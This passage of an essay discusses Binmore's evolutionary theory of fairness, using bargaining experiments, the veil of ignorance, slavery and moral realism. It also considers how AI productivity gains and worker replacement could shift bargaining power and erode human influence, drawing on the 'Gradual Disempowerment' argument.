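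Seabright explains how such a disposition could have survived. A person who will return a favour even when it no longer suits him is a safer partner than one who calculates each time. If others can recognize this trait, they will choose to deal with him. Seabright cites a theory that laughter evolved as a signal of goodwill because it is hard to fake. Binmore remarks that any newspaper is full of examples of successful deceit, and he doubts that people can reliably detect one another's dispositions.

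In *Evolutionary game theory and the normative theory of institutional design*, Ross (2006) argues that Gintis and Seabright overlook how Binmore's claims depend on the scale at which we view human evolution. Seabright takes this to imply, among other things, that unselfish behaviour may be only a short-run departure from self-interest, but replies that even small departures can change which arrangements are stable, so they belong in an account of how cooperation survives.

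Much of the argument is about how people's behaviour changes with experience. Binmore accepts that slightly more than half of people cooperate the first time they play a Prisoner's Dilemma. He expects game theory to predict well only if the problem is simple and the players have a real incentive and time to learn by trial and error. He cites two surveys of public goods experiments, which report that about 90 per cent of players end up contributing nothing.

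Supporters of strong reciprocity explain the decline differently. In experiments that Andreozzi reviews, over half of the participants would contribute if others did, and about 30 per cent would contribute nothing regardless. The first group may stop contributing because they see others free-riding, not because they have become more selfish. Supporters also point out that contributions rise again when experimenters form new groups. Contributions should stay low if players had simply learned that giving loses them money.

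Later experiments have strengthened Binmore's side. When Burton-Chellew and colleagues had people play with computers that contributed at random, many still matched the contributions they expected. They couldn't have been repaying kindness, so some apparent reciprocity must be confusion. Andreozzi and colleagues asked people about their willingness to contribute in every round, not only at the start. Most began as conditional cooperators, but by the tenth round about 60 per cent were purely selfish. Andreozzi concludes that learning explains more of the decline than defenders of reciprocity allow, but grants that the recovery in new groups is hard for Binmore to explain.

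In another experiment, workers could reward employers who paid them well by working harder, and many did, although the employers couldn't punish those who didn't. Binmore notes that workers made the smallest possible effort in 16 of the 26 final rounds where they could have returned the favour. But in the other ten, workers returned it even though they had nothing more to gain.

Binmore's own model of this experiment shows that the disagreement is narrow. It has eight employers and nine workers, each with a one in eight chance of being a committed reciprocator. Even the selfish players do best to cooperate until near the end, because one bad act could spoil everyone's cooperation. Seabright likewise says that a few genuine reciprocators can give everyone else a reason to behave well.

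Small amounts of unselfishness also matter to Binmore's theory. As the example of Eve's guilt showed, even a mild reluctance to reopen a deal can keep people at location 7 instead of 6. The experiments suggest that many people feel some of this reluctance, though it often weakens with experience when there are no penalties. Binmore concedes that he would have to rewrite substantial parts of *Natural Justice* if Gintis and Seabright were right, but he thinks its essential message would survive.

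### Compromises and choices behind a veil

Binmore's theory leads to three bargaining solutions in different circumstances. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) tested people's opinions of these solutions more directly. They asked adults in the United States to imagine a health department considering three proposals that affected three groups of equal size, and to choose the best compromise. In one case, one proposal would cut the cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and $101 for each of the other two, while another would cut it by $51 for every group. The first proposal has the larger sum of savings (203 against 153), but the second has the larger product (132,651 against 10,201).

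The table shows how often participants chose the option each rule ranks highest when the two rules disagreed, with 216 answers in each condition. Participants saw charts whose areas represented the sums, charts whose volumes represented the products, both kinds, or neither.

| Charts shown | Chose the larger product | Chose the larger sum |
|---|---|---|
| Areas | 76% | 12% |
| Volumes | 67% | 18% |
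| Both | 73% | 11% |
| None | 54% | 17% |

Participants favoured the product even with charts designed to draw attention to the sum. But many of those who saw no charts seem to have found the task confusing. When both rules favoured the same proposal, only 42 per cent of participants without charts chose it, not far above the 33 per cent expected from guessing.

Moore and colleagues also found that people preferred the proposal with the largest product to the one that was best for the worst-off group, so a simple wish to protect the worst off does not explain the results. The study is good evidence that something like the Nash product matches people's idea of a compromise, at least in the United States.

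This result supports Binmore's theory less clearly. The groups were the same size and their benefits came in the same units, so equal indices seem natural. With equal indices, people using his egalitarian rule should choose the proposal that is best for the worst-off group, and people who expect the health department to enforce the result should choose the largest sum. Binmore expects the Nash product to prevail only after the indices have had time to adapt, yet participants favoured it in problems they had never seen. This fits better with the theory of André and colleagues that our moral sense leads us directly to the Nash solution. Binmore could reply that the questions were hypothetical, with no money at stake and no chance to learn. Participants were also judging other people's interests from outside rather than choosing for themselves behind a veil.

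The political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer simulated Rawls's veil of ignorance in experiments that began in the 1980s. Groups of students had to agree on a principle for distributing income before they knew which income class they would draw, and the draw affected their pay. Most groups chose to maximize average income while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. Hardly any chose Rawls's difference principle, which would make the lowest income as high as possible. Moore and colleagues cite a similar result by Bruner, whose participants preferred the largest total to the best outcome for the worst off.

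These results count against Rawls's prediction about what people would choose, but not against Binmore's. Binmore expects people to choose roughly as utilitarians when someone, such as the philosopher-king, will enforce the deal. The experimenter filled that role by paying out whatever the group had agreed. The guaranteed minimum is also compatible with maximizing average utility, because an extra dollar is usually worth more to a poor person than to a rich one.

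His more distinctive prediction is that people will choose differently if nobody is committed to the draw, and none of these experiments tested it. An experimenter could test it with the Meeting Game, paying people according to the gains in the table. In one version, players would choose a location behind the veil and have to accept the roles they drew. In the other, anyone unhappy with the result could demand a new draw. If Binmore is right, players should choose location 8 in the first version and location 6 in the second. This would test the step in his argument where he differs most from Harsanyi, though it would not show why anyone outside a laboratory should respect a demand for a new draw.

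## What happens to fairness norms when AI shifts bargaining power?

Most experiments on Binmore's theory use problems whose terms stay fixed, but his distinction between the short run and the medium run matters most when the terms change. Artificial intelligence (AI) could change them for many people at once, by making some more productive and others easier to replace. If the theory is right, an old fairness norm would help the weaker party when some people become more productive, but not when some become easier to replace.

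### When a shared resource becomes worth more to one side

Suppose Adam and Eve share a workshop for 100 hours a week. Each hour is worth one unit of utility to whoever uses it, and neither gets anything if they can't agree, so the status quo is (0, 0). Their social indices are equal. They take 50 hours each, which is both the egalitarian solution and the Nash bargaining solution, so imitation leaves the indices unchanged.

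Adam then acquires an AI system that lets him do twice as much in an hour. The efficient agreements used to satisfy *x*ₐ + *x*ₑ = 100. They now satisfy

*x*ₐ/2 + *x*ₑ = 100

In the short run, the standard of comparison stays the same. If nobody enforces the deal, equal indices still require equal gains, so Adam and Eve get about 67 each. Adam needs only a third of the hours to reach that payoff, and Eve gets the rest, so she benefits from a machine she doesn't own.

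In the medium run, Adam's index rises until the fair deal matches the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of their gains. That product is about 4,444 when each gets 67 but 5,000 when Adam gets 100 and Eve gets 50, so Adam's index must become twice Eve's. They go back to 50 hours each, and Eve's gain falls from 67 to 50, where it started.

| | Adam's hours | Eve's hours | Adam's payoff | Eve's payoff |
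|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI system | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Short run, no enforcer | 33 | 67 | 67 | 67 |
| Short run, with an enforcer | 100 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| Medium run | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50 |

With an enforcer, the old indices leave Eve with nothing. People behind the veil of ignorance would maximize the sum of payoffs, and every hour now produces more when Adam has it, so they would give him all the hours. Each would accept an even chance of 200 or nothing. The result is this extreme because each hour is worth as much as the last. If the first few hours mattered most, Eve would keep some of them. But a slow-moving standard helps her only if the norm is egalitarian in Binmore's sense.

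In the long run, tastes change too. Suppose Eve gets used to having little time in the workshop, so that her utility becomes the square root of her hours. The Nash bargaining solution then gives her only a third of the hours, because she has less to gain by holding out for more. If instead Adam gets used to his higher output and values it half as much, the hours are still split equally, since the solution does not depend on the units used to measure his utility. We can't tell from the example which of these changes to expect.

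### When one side can manage without the other

Now suppose that the AI system leaves Adam's productivity in the workshop unchanged but gives him something to fall back on. If he and Eve can't agree, he gets 40 and she still gets nothing. Their payoffs in any efficient agreement again add up to 100. With equal indices, they split the remaining 60 equally, so he gets 70 and she gets 30.

That is also the Nash bargaining solution, so Eve loses 20 units at once and the indices never need to change. She can't appeal to the old norm, because that norm now measures gains from the new status quo. The same would happen if Adam's fallback stayed at 0 and hers dropped to −40. The two solutions match exactly here because the efficient agreements lie on a straight line. In the Meeting Game, where they don't, the indices had to adjust somewhat after a similar change in the status quo.

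If Adam's fallback is *a*, Eve gets (100 − *a*)/2, so she gets 5 when it is 90. When it is 100, she gets nothing, whatever her social index, because the norm shares only the gains from cooperation and there are none.

*If Evolution Favours Fairness, Why Does Inequality Persist?*, an LSE blog post about models of bargaining between social groups, considers differences of this kind as one of three forms of group power. These differences can come from threats or from the cultural setting. One of the post's examples is a household whose members must divide up the work.

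In practice, the first change affects people who share something scarce and need each other's agreement. For example, two research teams might share a laboratory instrument when one of them learns to analyse its data twice as fast with AI. The second change is closer to the case of an employer who could have software do the work if talks with the staff broke down. AI can also improve the weaker party's fallback, for instance if a translator uses it to find clients abroad and no longer depends on a single publisher.

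Often both changes will happen together. If Adam becomes twice as productive and gains a fallback of 40, the old norm gives him about 93 and Eve about 53. For a while Eve is slightly better off than she was before AI, and people might reasonably conclude that it has done her no harm. Once the indices adapt, Adam gets 120 and Eve gets 40.

### Do sharing norms lag behind the economy?

These results depend on standards of fairness changing more slowly than technology. Some of the best evidence that sharing rules can be rigid comes from farming. Under a cropshare contract, a tenant pays the landlord with part of the harvest. Almost everywhere researchers have looked, the two split the harvest in simple fractions such as one half, three fifths or two thirds. According to *The Terms of Agricultural Contracts* (2000), these fractions respond only weakly to the quality of the land, the wages tenants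 could earn elsewhere and the riskiness of the returns.

Young and Burke (2001), in *Competition and Custom in Economic Contracts*, explain this with a model in which landowners and tenants renew their contracts from time to time and care about both their expected returns and following local practice. The model predicts regions where nearly everyone uses the same terms, with abrupt changes at the boundaries. It also predicts that differences between regions roughly follow average differences in economic conditions, while very different farms within a region use the same contract. Young and Burke compared these predictions with contracts in Illinois and found considerable support for them.

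Suppose two neighbouring farms both divide the crop equally between landlord and tenant. If one yields 200 bushels an acre and the other 150, the first tenant gets 100 bushels an acre and the second gets 75, even if they work equally hard. A landlord with good land could probably find a tenant willing to take less than half, but custom discourages him from asking.

This is evidence of rigidity across places. Young and Burke did not measure how long a share survives after conditions change, but a delay is a natural inference from their model. If one farm's circumstances change, its owner and tenant still have to consider what their neighbours do. If a whole region's circumstances change, the custom may last for some time and then give way quickly as more people abandon it.

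*Customs and incentives in contracts* (2009), by Douglas Allen and Dean Lueck, disputes the role of custom. A tenant who keeps only part of the crop has less reason to tend it carefully and may wear out the landowner's soil, a problem economists call moral hazard. Allen and Lueck argue that moral hazard across many inputs best explains the pattern of shares, and they find support for this in data on more than 3,000 contracts. If they are right, the uniform shares may be good contracts rather than customs. Researchers could test the two explanations by following the same farms through a change in technology and checking whether shares change as soon as the incentives do.

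Even if custom explains the shares, that custom divides bushels, whereas Binmore's indices compare gains in utility. In the workshop, if Adam and Eve follow a rigid rule of half the hours each, they go straight to (100, 50) when he becomes twice as productive, and Eve never gets her temporary gain. She benefits only if people keep comparing her gain with Adam's. Many real norms concern percentages, hours or rates of pay, so a norm can be very slow to change and still give the weaker party no share of the other's gain.

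Over much longer periods, norms of equality seem to follow the economy. Ślepowroński describes a U-shaped history in which our closest ape relatives mostly live in hierarchies, human foragers became strongly egalitarian, and hierarchy returned around the time of agriculture. He also discusses the view that our moral psychology evolved for small groups and fits modern societies badly. On that view, the inherited form of our moral thinking lags ten thousand years behind. Binmore expects the social indices to change much faster, because people acquire them by imitation.

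### What is happening to workers?

If AI is already weakening workers' bargaining position, the clearest signs are among young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 had declined in the jobs most exposed to AI, relative to other jobs. Employment of more experienced workers was stable or growing, so the study does not show that AI was displacing workers generally.

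Employment is only indirect evidence about bargaining power. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors also found that the adjustment was happening mainly through employment, with little change in pay. This would make sense if employers feel bound by existing ideas of fair pay for their current employees but feel they owe nothing to people they haven't hired. A fairness norm would then protect current employees, and the losses would fall on newcomers. This explanation is inferred from the theory, and there are more ordinary ones. For example, employers may find it cheaper to leave a vacancy unfilled than to cut pay or dismiss someone.

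Wages and the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, would be more informative together than separately. Suppose Eve is a worker, Adam is her employer and their payoffs are incomes. If he becomes twice as productive, her share of their total income stays at one half under the old norm and falls to one third once the indices adapt, leaving her income at 50, the same as before AI. If his fallback improves instead, her income and her share both fall at once. A falling labour share with steady wages would therefore suggest that employers were keeping the benefits of higher productivity. A fall in both would suggest instead that employers had become better able to do without their workers. This test is rough, because trade, interest rates and changes in the mix of industries also affect both figures.

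### People whose work nobody needs

The theory is bleakest when Adam can do as well alone as with Eve. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that something like this could happen to humanity as a whole. They think step-by-step improvements in AI could erode people's influence over the economy, culture and the state enough to cause an existential catastrophe, even without a sudden leap in capability or a hostile AI system. Ordinary incentives could bring this about, as companies and governments replaced people with cheaper or better machines.

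Part of the argument is that institutions have served people partly because the institutions needed them. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes and labour has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. If machines produced most of the wealth, the government would have less to lose by neglecting its citizens.

The folk theorem helps explain why being needed gives people power. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Eve can deter Adam from cheating because she can reduce his payoff from 2 to 1 in every later round. If a machine would give him 2 without her, he loses nothing when she stops cooperating. She would lose this power even if the law stayed the same and she kept her vote. In a passage that Ślepowroński quotes, Binmore treats power as part of the rules of the game of life. Those rules determine which social contracts are feasible, and AI could change them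 directly.

Seabright notes that modern industrial workers, unlike slaves, could not do their jobs well in chains. Their employers therefore have a practical reason to leave them free. If machines did those jobs, that reason would disappear, although many other reasons not to enslave people would remain.

Vanderschraaf's answer to a similar worry about people who can't contribute is hard to apply here, because it relies on workers' fear of losing their own claim to support. Someone who owned enough machines to meet all his needs would not have that fear.

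One reply to *Gradual Disempowerment* is that people can keep power without working. Pensioners in many democracies do little paid work but have a great deal of influence over elections, and people can own shares in the companies that profit from AI, which would give them a better fallback. But pensioners live in societies that still depend on other people's labour, so their example does not show that political rights would survive if hardly anyone's labour mattered. Votes and property also give people power only when officials respect those rights, and in Binmore's theory officials are players with their own interests.

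*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) challenges the gradual scenarios, including the one in *Gradual Disempowerment* and another by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, for assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people slowly lose power. This assumption needs defending, because people who see their position getting worse can strike, vote for restrictions or refuse to buy the products. They would have most of these options early on, when their cooperation still mattered. A slow loss of power gives them more time to react than a sudden one, but it may also be harder to notice, and each step may benefit enough people to prevent a united response.

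Kulveit and colleagues do not regard the outcome as inevitable. They think people can still strengthen their influence, and they call for research, international coordination and comprehensive regulation. Binmore thinks people can change a social contract simply because they want to, provided that enough of them have similar aims and are close enough to "the levers of power". On that view, a population that waited until its labour was worthless might agree completely about what it wanted but have no means of getting it.

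### Does a lag protect people or only delay the loss?

In the workshop, Eve benefits from the delay even if she eventually loses her whole gain. Suppose the ratio of Adam's index to hers rises steadily from 1 to 2 over ten years. Her payoff falls from 67 to 50 during that time but averages about 57.5, compared with 50 if the indices had adapted immediately.

She could also use the time to improve her position permanently. If she saved or retrained until her fallback was 20, the Nash bargaining solution would move from (100, 50) to (80, 60). She would then keep 10 of the 17 units she had gained, because her bargaining position would have changed as well as the norm. Governments could do something similar for many people at once by giving them income or assets that don't depend on employment.

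Repeated shocks would help her too, as long as they came faster than the indices adjusted. If Adam's productivity doubled again while the indices were still equal, the old norm would give each party 80, while bargaining would give him 200 and her 50. But Adam would also have more reason to abandon the norm. It would give him 33 units less than bargaining after the first doubling and 120 less after the second. The speed at which the indices change presumably depends on how much the stronger party stands to gain.

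Laws and regulations lag as well. Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, observe that democratic feedback and regulation take years or decades to work, while technology changes quickly. In one of their examples, a powerful company uses AI to get permits for a project that displaces many people before they can respond democratically. The delay favours the stronger party because the old rules did not anticipate what it can now do. Whether a lag protects the weak therefore depends on what the old norm or law requires in the new situation.

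AI systems could lengthen the lag if people relied on them for advice about what is fair. Language models learn from existing text, which contains existing ideas about fair pay, rent and housework. If millions of people consulted the same few models, the advice could work like a local custom in Young and Burke's model, but one that covered much of the world. Anyone who proposed new terms would face someone who had already read a model's advice that the old terms were fair. This is speculation, and it assumes that the models would reproduce the comparison of gains behind a norm. If a model had only learned to recommend "half each", Adam and Eve would move straight to (100, 50) by following its advice.

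Edelman and colleagues propose that AI systems should represent the reasons behind people's values, so that the systems can apply values people have already endorsed to new situations. They also want systems to distinguish changes in values that people would endorse on reflection from changes caused by outside pressure. If the indices shifted only because Adam gained power, that might count as outside pressure. An AI system built this way could keep recommending 67 each after bargaining had moved to (100, 50), but it would need to justify keeping the older standard.

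Other uses of AI would shorten the lag. Developers can retrain their models on recent agreements, and Edelman and colleagues describe methods that could let artificial agents learn a group's norms from only a few demonstrations. More importantly, Binmore thinks people rely on fairness when they have no time to bargain. If Adam and Eve each had an AI agent that could negotiate over the workshop in a few seconds, they would need to rely on fairness much less. Adam could tell his agent to get the best deal it could, and he would reach (100, 50) without waiting for anyone's idea of fairness to change.

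## Does the fact that a fairness norm evolved give anyone a reason to follow it?

In a society that calls location 6 fair, Adam has an obvious reason to go there, because Eve will be there and he gets only 4 if he misses her. But this reason depends on what Eve will do today. It would be just as strong if a king had picked location 6 last week, and it would disappear if everyone switched to location 7, however long the old norm had taken to evolve. It is harder to say whether Adam ought to respect the norm when he could gain by ignoring it, and whether Eve would be mistaken if she thought it unjust.

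In the *Treatise*, Hume remarked that writers on morality start with claims about what is the case and then slip into claims about what ought to be. He asked them to explain the step, since he could not see how the second kind of claim could follow from the first. Suppose a fairness norm kept our ancestors from starving and people still use it. To conclude that Adam ought to use it, we need another premise, about what he wants or what matters.

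Binmore calls his theory descriptive and says that he has no source of moral authority, though he thinks nobody else has one either. His hopes for a better society are accidents of his upbringing and would have been different had he grown up in another culture, but he has them all the same. As Ślepowroński observes, this leaves Binmore with only hypothetical imperatives, or advice of the form "if you want this, do that". Binmore treats even "good" and "right" as descriptions of an existing social contract. In his view, people get their idea of the good from how their society selects an equilibrium, and their idea of the right from the rules that keep it there. Neither idea helps them decide which equilibrium to move to next.

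### A tool for reformers

Binmore nevertheless has advice to give. In *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*, Binmore compares the original position to something we find in a toolbox when the house needs repairs. Nature has supplied it, and we may as well use it to improve our lives. He hopes that people who understand how they settle small matters with it could also use it for large political compromises. His argument has roughly these steps:

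1. Many people want their descendants to live in a fairer society.
2. A reform will last only if it leads to an equilibrium that the society can reach with the power available to the reformers.
3. Several equilibria are usually within reach, so reformers need a way to agree on one.
4. People already use the original position to settle everyday questions, and they share the standards of comparison it requires.
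5. They will not consent to a reform that seems unfair by those standards.
6. People who want a fairer society should therefore use the original position, with the standards they already have, to choose among the equilibria within reach.

Hume could not object to this argument, because its first premise states a want and its conclusion applies only to people who have that want. The argument barely depends on evolution. The fourth premise would support the conclusion just as well if everyone had learned the procedure at school, and the procedure's evolutionary history matters only as a sign that the habit is deeply ingrained.

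If "fairer" means fairer by present standards, the argument supports bringing large institutions into line with those standards, but it gives no help to someone who objects to the standards themselves. Ślepowroński also complains that Binmore never says what using fairness on a large scale would involve. It might mean compulsory sharing, higher taxes on the rich or something else. Binmore does not apply his model to social security or public health, though one might have expected him to.

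### From the dinner table to the state

Binmore often warns against using a norm outside the setting in which it evolved. In his lecture he tells a story from the zoologist Konrad Lorenz, who put a young jackdaw on a marble-topped table and watched it go through all the motions of taking a bath, although it had never bathed before. Binmore thinks people behave similarly when they apply moral rules to problems the rules don't fit.

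Ślepowroński applies these warnings to Binmore's own theory. If fairness evolved for corridors and shared dishes, a national tax system may be another marble table. Nearly all of Binmore's foragers belong to what anthropologists call immediate-return societies, whose members eat what they find within a few days. Farmers and herders wait much longer for their returns and can become much richer. Ślepowroński thinks a forager's social contract would probably serve farmers and herders badly, and that they might have to choose between the happiness that comes from fairness and that which comes from plenty. He finds nothing in Binmore's theory to help them choose.

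Binmore can reply that he wants to borrow the foragers' procedure, not their way of life. People behind a veil of ignorance care how much there is to divide, and they would not choose a rule that left them poorer in every position. The students in Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiments agreed behind a veil on how to distribute income, which is a large-scale question. Ross evidently saw no objection to large-scale uses either, since in *Evolutionary game theory and the normative theory of institutional design* he derived from his version of the theory a new basis for choosing between socialism and "whiggery", Binmore's name for his own reforming liberalism.

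The reply is a good defense of the procedure, but the procedure needs social indices. Two housemates have to agree on only one ratio between their indices, while a country with a thousand recognizably different social positions needs 999, and its citizens would have to agree on them although most have never met. The students avoided this difficulty because they were dividing money and had no reason to count one person's dollar as worth more than another's.

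Ślepowroński also objects that Binmore recommends the original position without comparing it with the alternatives. Floods and epidemics are difficult cases for Binmore, because societies facing them usually put someone in command. Ślepowroński would compare devices by how well they handle large numbers of people and scattered information, the resources needed to enforce them, whether they work among people who differ, and how they distribute the benefits. He expects a mixture to do best. Local bodies could use fairness to share common resources, while higher authorities protect courts, basic liberties and the right to leave, because a local idea of fairness can harden into something like a caste system.

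A defender of Binmore might answer that people behind a veil could choose this mixture themselves. Someone who did not know whether she would be stranded by a flood or steering a rescue boat would probably want one person to direct the boats. The original position would then be a standard for choosing among coordination devices instead of a rival to them. But the toolbox argument doesn't support that use, because it relies on the original position being a familiar way to avoid quarrels, and nobody is familiar with using it to design emergency services. Ślepowroński's account is also incomplete, because he needs some view of fairness to say which distribution of benefits is better.

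### Indices that have adapted to inequality

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen has long argued that people at the bottom of a society learn to live with their situation, partly in order to survive. This is a problem for anyone who judges a society by how satisfied its members are. Qizilbash (2007), in *The Adaptation Problem, Evolution and Normative Economics*, argues that it is also a problem for Binmore, because social evolution forms the empathetic preferences that people use to compare their gains.

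Suppose that Adam owns land, Eve works on it, and they have 100 units to divide. If they don't agree, both get nothing. Adam is a much tougher bargainer and gets 80. Over the years people come to think this split is fair, so Adam's social index becomes four times Eve's. Adam and Eve then go behind the veil of ignorance, with nobody to enforce their deal. Neither knows who will be the landowner, but both believe that a landowner should gain four times as much as a labourer, so they choose 80 and 20. Rawls wanted the veil to keep social status out of the choice, but here status still affects it through the indices, and Eve gets the same 20 units as before.

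Binmore would say he never expected the veil to remove the effects of power. If a philosopher tells Adam and Eve that equal indices are correct but persuades neither of them, both will go on expecting 80 and 20. Binmore thinks that arguments about what would be fair in an ideal world only get in the way of practical reformers. He is probably right that a standard people don't share won't coordinate them. But this makes the original position odd to recommend to reformers, since it will change the division only where the indices have not yet adjusted to the balance of power.

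Binmore has a stronger argument when he points out that people use different standards in different contexts. A landowner and a labourer might treat each other as equals in a lifeboat, and a reformer could ask why they don't do so at harvest time. But Binmore's theory gives no reason to prefer the standard they use in the lifeboat to the one they use on the farm. The landowner could just as consistently apply the farm's standard to the lifeboat and demand more room.

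### Division by threat

In his complaint about Matthew and his trumpet, Rawls wrote that "to each according to his threat advantage is hardly a principle of fairness" (1958 essay, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

An example shows why someone might agree. Two neighbours, Adam and Eve, can gain 100 units between them by sharing a well, and their social indices are equal. In one version, Adam has a small well of his own, worth 20 to him if they fail to agree. They split the remaining 80 equally, so he gets 60 and she gets 40. In another version, he has no other well but can spoil Eve's garden, which would leave her at −20. The gains over the status quo now add up to 120. They split these equally, so he again gets 60 and she gets 40. Most people would see a moral difference between owning a well and threatening a garden, but the Nash bargaining solution and the egalitarian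 solution both give the same split in either case.

In *Theories of Justice* (1989), the British political philosopher Brian Barry distinguished two kinds of theory that give different reasons for following just rules. In a theory of justice as mutual advantage, just rules are those that each person can accept as the best deal available given everyone's bargaining power, and people follow them out of long-term self-interest. In a theory of justice as impartiality, just rules are those that people could defend to one another without appealing to who is stronger, and people follow them because they want to be able to justify their conduct. Barry thought that Hume and Rawls had each mixed the two.

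Binmore combines mutual advantage with a veil of ignorance more deliberately. In Barry's terms, the result is still a theory of mutual advantage, because Binmore expects fair deals to match what bargaining would have produced anyway.

Binmore also tries to explain why Rawls's maxim sounds convincing. Fairness norms usually work so smoothly that nobody notices them, and people argue about them only when they fail. He thinks philosophers have drawn their principles from these failures and so misunderstood how fairness ordinarily works. He may be right, but the cases people argue about are also the ones where they want advice.

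His better defence concerns stability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, some contract theorists prefer to assume that the parties are self-interested, because the resulting rules will hold even among people who fall short of moral ideals. If Adam can spoil the garden without losing anything himself, he may not accept 50 units for long. Other theorists object that people who can trust one another would find such rules silly and inefficient.

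The well example partly supports both sides. Suppose the other villagers despise people who spoil gardens and would stop trading with Adam if he did it, so that he would lose 20. The status quo is then −20 for each, and the neighbours divide the well's benefits 50–50. Adam's threat strengthens his bargaining position only if the villagers tolerate it. Bargaining power therefore depends partly on what people already consider unjust, and Binmore cannot treat it simply as a fact that comes before morality.

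### Those with nothing to bargain with

Some individuals can neither help nor threaten anybody. If fairness is a way of balancing power, it is hard to see how they could have any claim under it. Hume accepted this consequence. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he imagined rational creatures so weak that they could never make us feel their resentment. He thought humanity would require us to treat them gently, but we would be under no restraint of justice. He believed we stand in this relation to animals. He added that Europeans had been tempted to see Indians the same way, and had abandoned justice and even humanity in dealing with them.

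Severely disabled people have the best prospects under Binmore's theory. In Vanderschraaf's game, a rule protecting them can be stable, and others have a reason to want such a rule because anyone may have a disabling accident and prospective parents do not know what care their child will need. But this is a reason to buy insurance, and it weakens as people learn more about their own risks. A couple whose genetic tests had ruled out a condition would have less reason to pay for the care of children born with it.

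Future generations are in a worse position. Generations overlap, so today's workers will one day depend on people who are now children, and would be unwise to leave them a ruined economy. But this doesn't protect someone born three hundred years from now beside a leaking store of nuclear waste, because everyone who could have been penalized for the leak will be dead.

In Binmore's theory, animals have only human sympathy to rely on. His idea of utility covers whatever people care about, so an animal lover can bargain on a pig's behalf. The pig's welfare then counts only as one of that person's preferences, like a taste for a quiet street. Suppose a ban on narrow cages would leave farmers 10 units worse off, and their neighbours care enough about pigs to value it at 12. The neighbours could compensate the farmers in return for the ban. If the neighbours lost interest, the ban would end, even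 though the cages would make the pigs suffer just as much as before.

Binmore could say that he is explaining how people coordinate, and that people can protect everyone else through sympathy and other parts of morality. That limit is reasonable in a descriptive theory, but it is a serious gap in advice to reformers, because reforms of farming, energy and social care often matter most to those who cannot bargain. Rawls's theory has a similar but smaller gap. He assumed that the parties represent people able to cooperate throughout their lives, put off the question of severe disability, and left animals outside his account of justice.

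### Was ancient slavery wrong?

Slavery in antiquity was about as stable as a social institution can be, so it is a good test of whether Binmore can call a stable norm wrong. He thinks it would have been hopeless to campaign against slavery then, and equally hopeless to campaign for the emancipation of women when even Spinoza wrote that women were naturally inferior.

Binmore has few grounds for condemning slavery. It lasted for many centuries, so he cannot say that it was bound to collapse. He also cannot call it wasteful on the ground that everyone would have been better off without it, because many masters would have lost by abolition. The egalitarian rule does not always make slavery unfair either, even with equal indices. Suppose that a master and a slave divide 100 units, and that the master can make the slave's life 100 units worse than nothing if she refuses to work. An equal division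 of gains then gives the master all 100 units and the slave none, because she also gains 100 by escaping punishment.

Binmore is left with only his own feelings to appeal to. He can say that he detests slavery and would join others to end it, but not that Aristotle made a mistake that Aristotle would have had to acknowledge. Binmore would not consider this a defect, since he thinks that every opponent of slavery is in the same position and that some claim an authority they don't have.

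A less violent history would not settle whether anyone has a reason to follow a norm either. Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd's model, which the Max Planck Institute of Economics' *Papers 2007* (2007) summarizes, produces lasting inequality between groups even though people learn only in ways that increase their own economic gains. The model requires groups that learn mostly from their own members and can profit from specializing and trading. An account of how slavery or hierarchy arose does not supply the premises needed to object to them. Someone who objects to slavery because of the violence needs a premise about violence, and someone who objects to hierarchy in general needs one about inequality.

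Binmore's claim that protest would have been futile does not settle whether slavery was wrong, since a person can think an institution abominable and see no way to end it. The claim is also less secure than he suggests. Aristotle reports in his *Politics* that some people already thought slavery contrary to nature and based only on law and force. In the fourth century AD, the bishop Gregory of Nyssa condemned the owning of slaves in a sermon. Slavery survived both criticisms, which is some evidence for Binmore's claim. But a social contract depends on what people expect others to accept, and arguments can change those expectations. British abolitionists in the 1780s circulated a picture of a kneeling slave with the words "Am I not a man and a brother?" They were asking people to treat a stranger as kin, which is how Binmore thinks fairness spread beyond the family.

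*Binmore's Humeanism* (2006) argues that Binmore and Hume both tend to draw sweeping conclusions about human nature, and about what can morally be required of people, from the limited evidence of history.

### Do evolutionary explanations undermine ideal theories too?

People who learn that their sense of fairness reflects old balances of power may stop trusting it. Hédoin (2018), in *Naturalism and Moral Conventionalism*, argues that Binmore's approach is vulnerable to this kind of moral scepticism. One could answer that fairness norms are conventions and need no deeper truth behind them, but Hédoin thinks this reduces morality to just another pattern of behaviour. Ślepowroński concludes more narrowly that people can come to distrust fairness norms without doubting the rest of morality.

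Followers of Rawls also face this question. In *Fairness*, Binmore (2020) complains that traditional philosophers consider evolution irrelevant to morality, and he asks where they think moral principles come from. In his view, the original position appeals to Rawls's readers because they recognize something they already do. If he is right, their confidence in it has the same origins as the norm for sharing a dish.

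The philosopher Sharon Street makes the general argument in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). She argues against realism about value, the view that some things are valuable whatever anyone thinks. Natural selection has had a large influence on what people value, and a realist has to explain how that influence is related to the truth about value. If they are unrelated, it would be a remarkable coincidence for our values to be correct. If they are related, the realist seems to have to claim that our ancestors had more children because they could perceive truths about value. Street thinks a simpler explanation is enough. Parents who felt they had reason to feed their children left more descendants, whether or not any independent truth supported the feeling.

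The philosopher David Enoch argues that moral realists can explain why evolved values would match moral truths without appealing to coincidence. Suppose that survival is, on the whole, good. Selection favours creatures that value what helps them survive, so it will push their values toward the truth even if they never perceive it. Critics object that Enoch assumes a moral truth to defend our knowledge of moral truths. Realists answer that nobody can show that the senses are reliable without using them. The comparison helps them only up to a point, because we can check sight against touch, but it is not clear what we could check our values against.

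Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defend realism differently, arguing that careful reasoning has led people to principles that selection would not have favoured, such as giving a stranger's good the same weight as one's own. Street could reply, in line with her argument, that people can reason about values only by starting from some they already hold. This is a fair point, though people who started from inherited beliefs about number and space have worked out a great deal of mathematics that would have been of no use to early humans.

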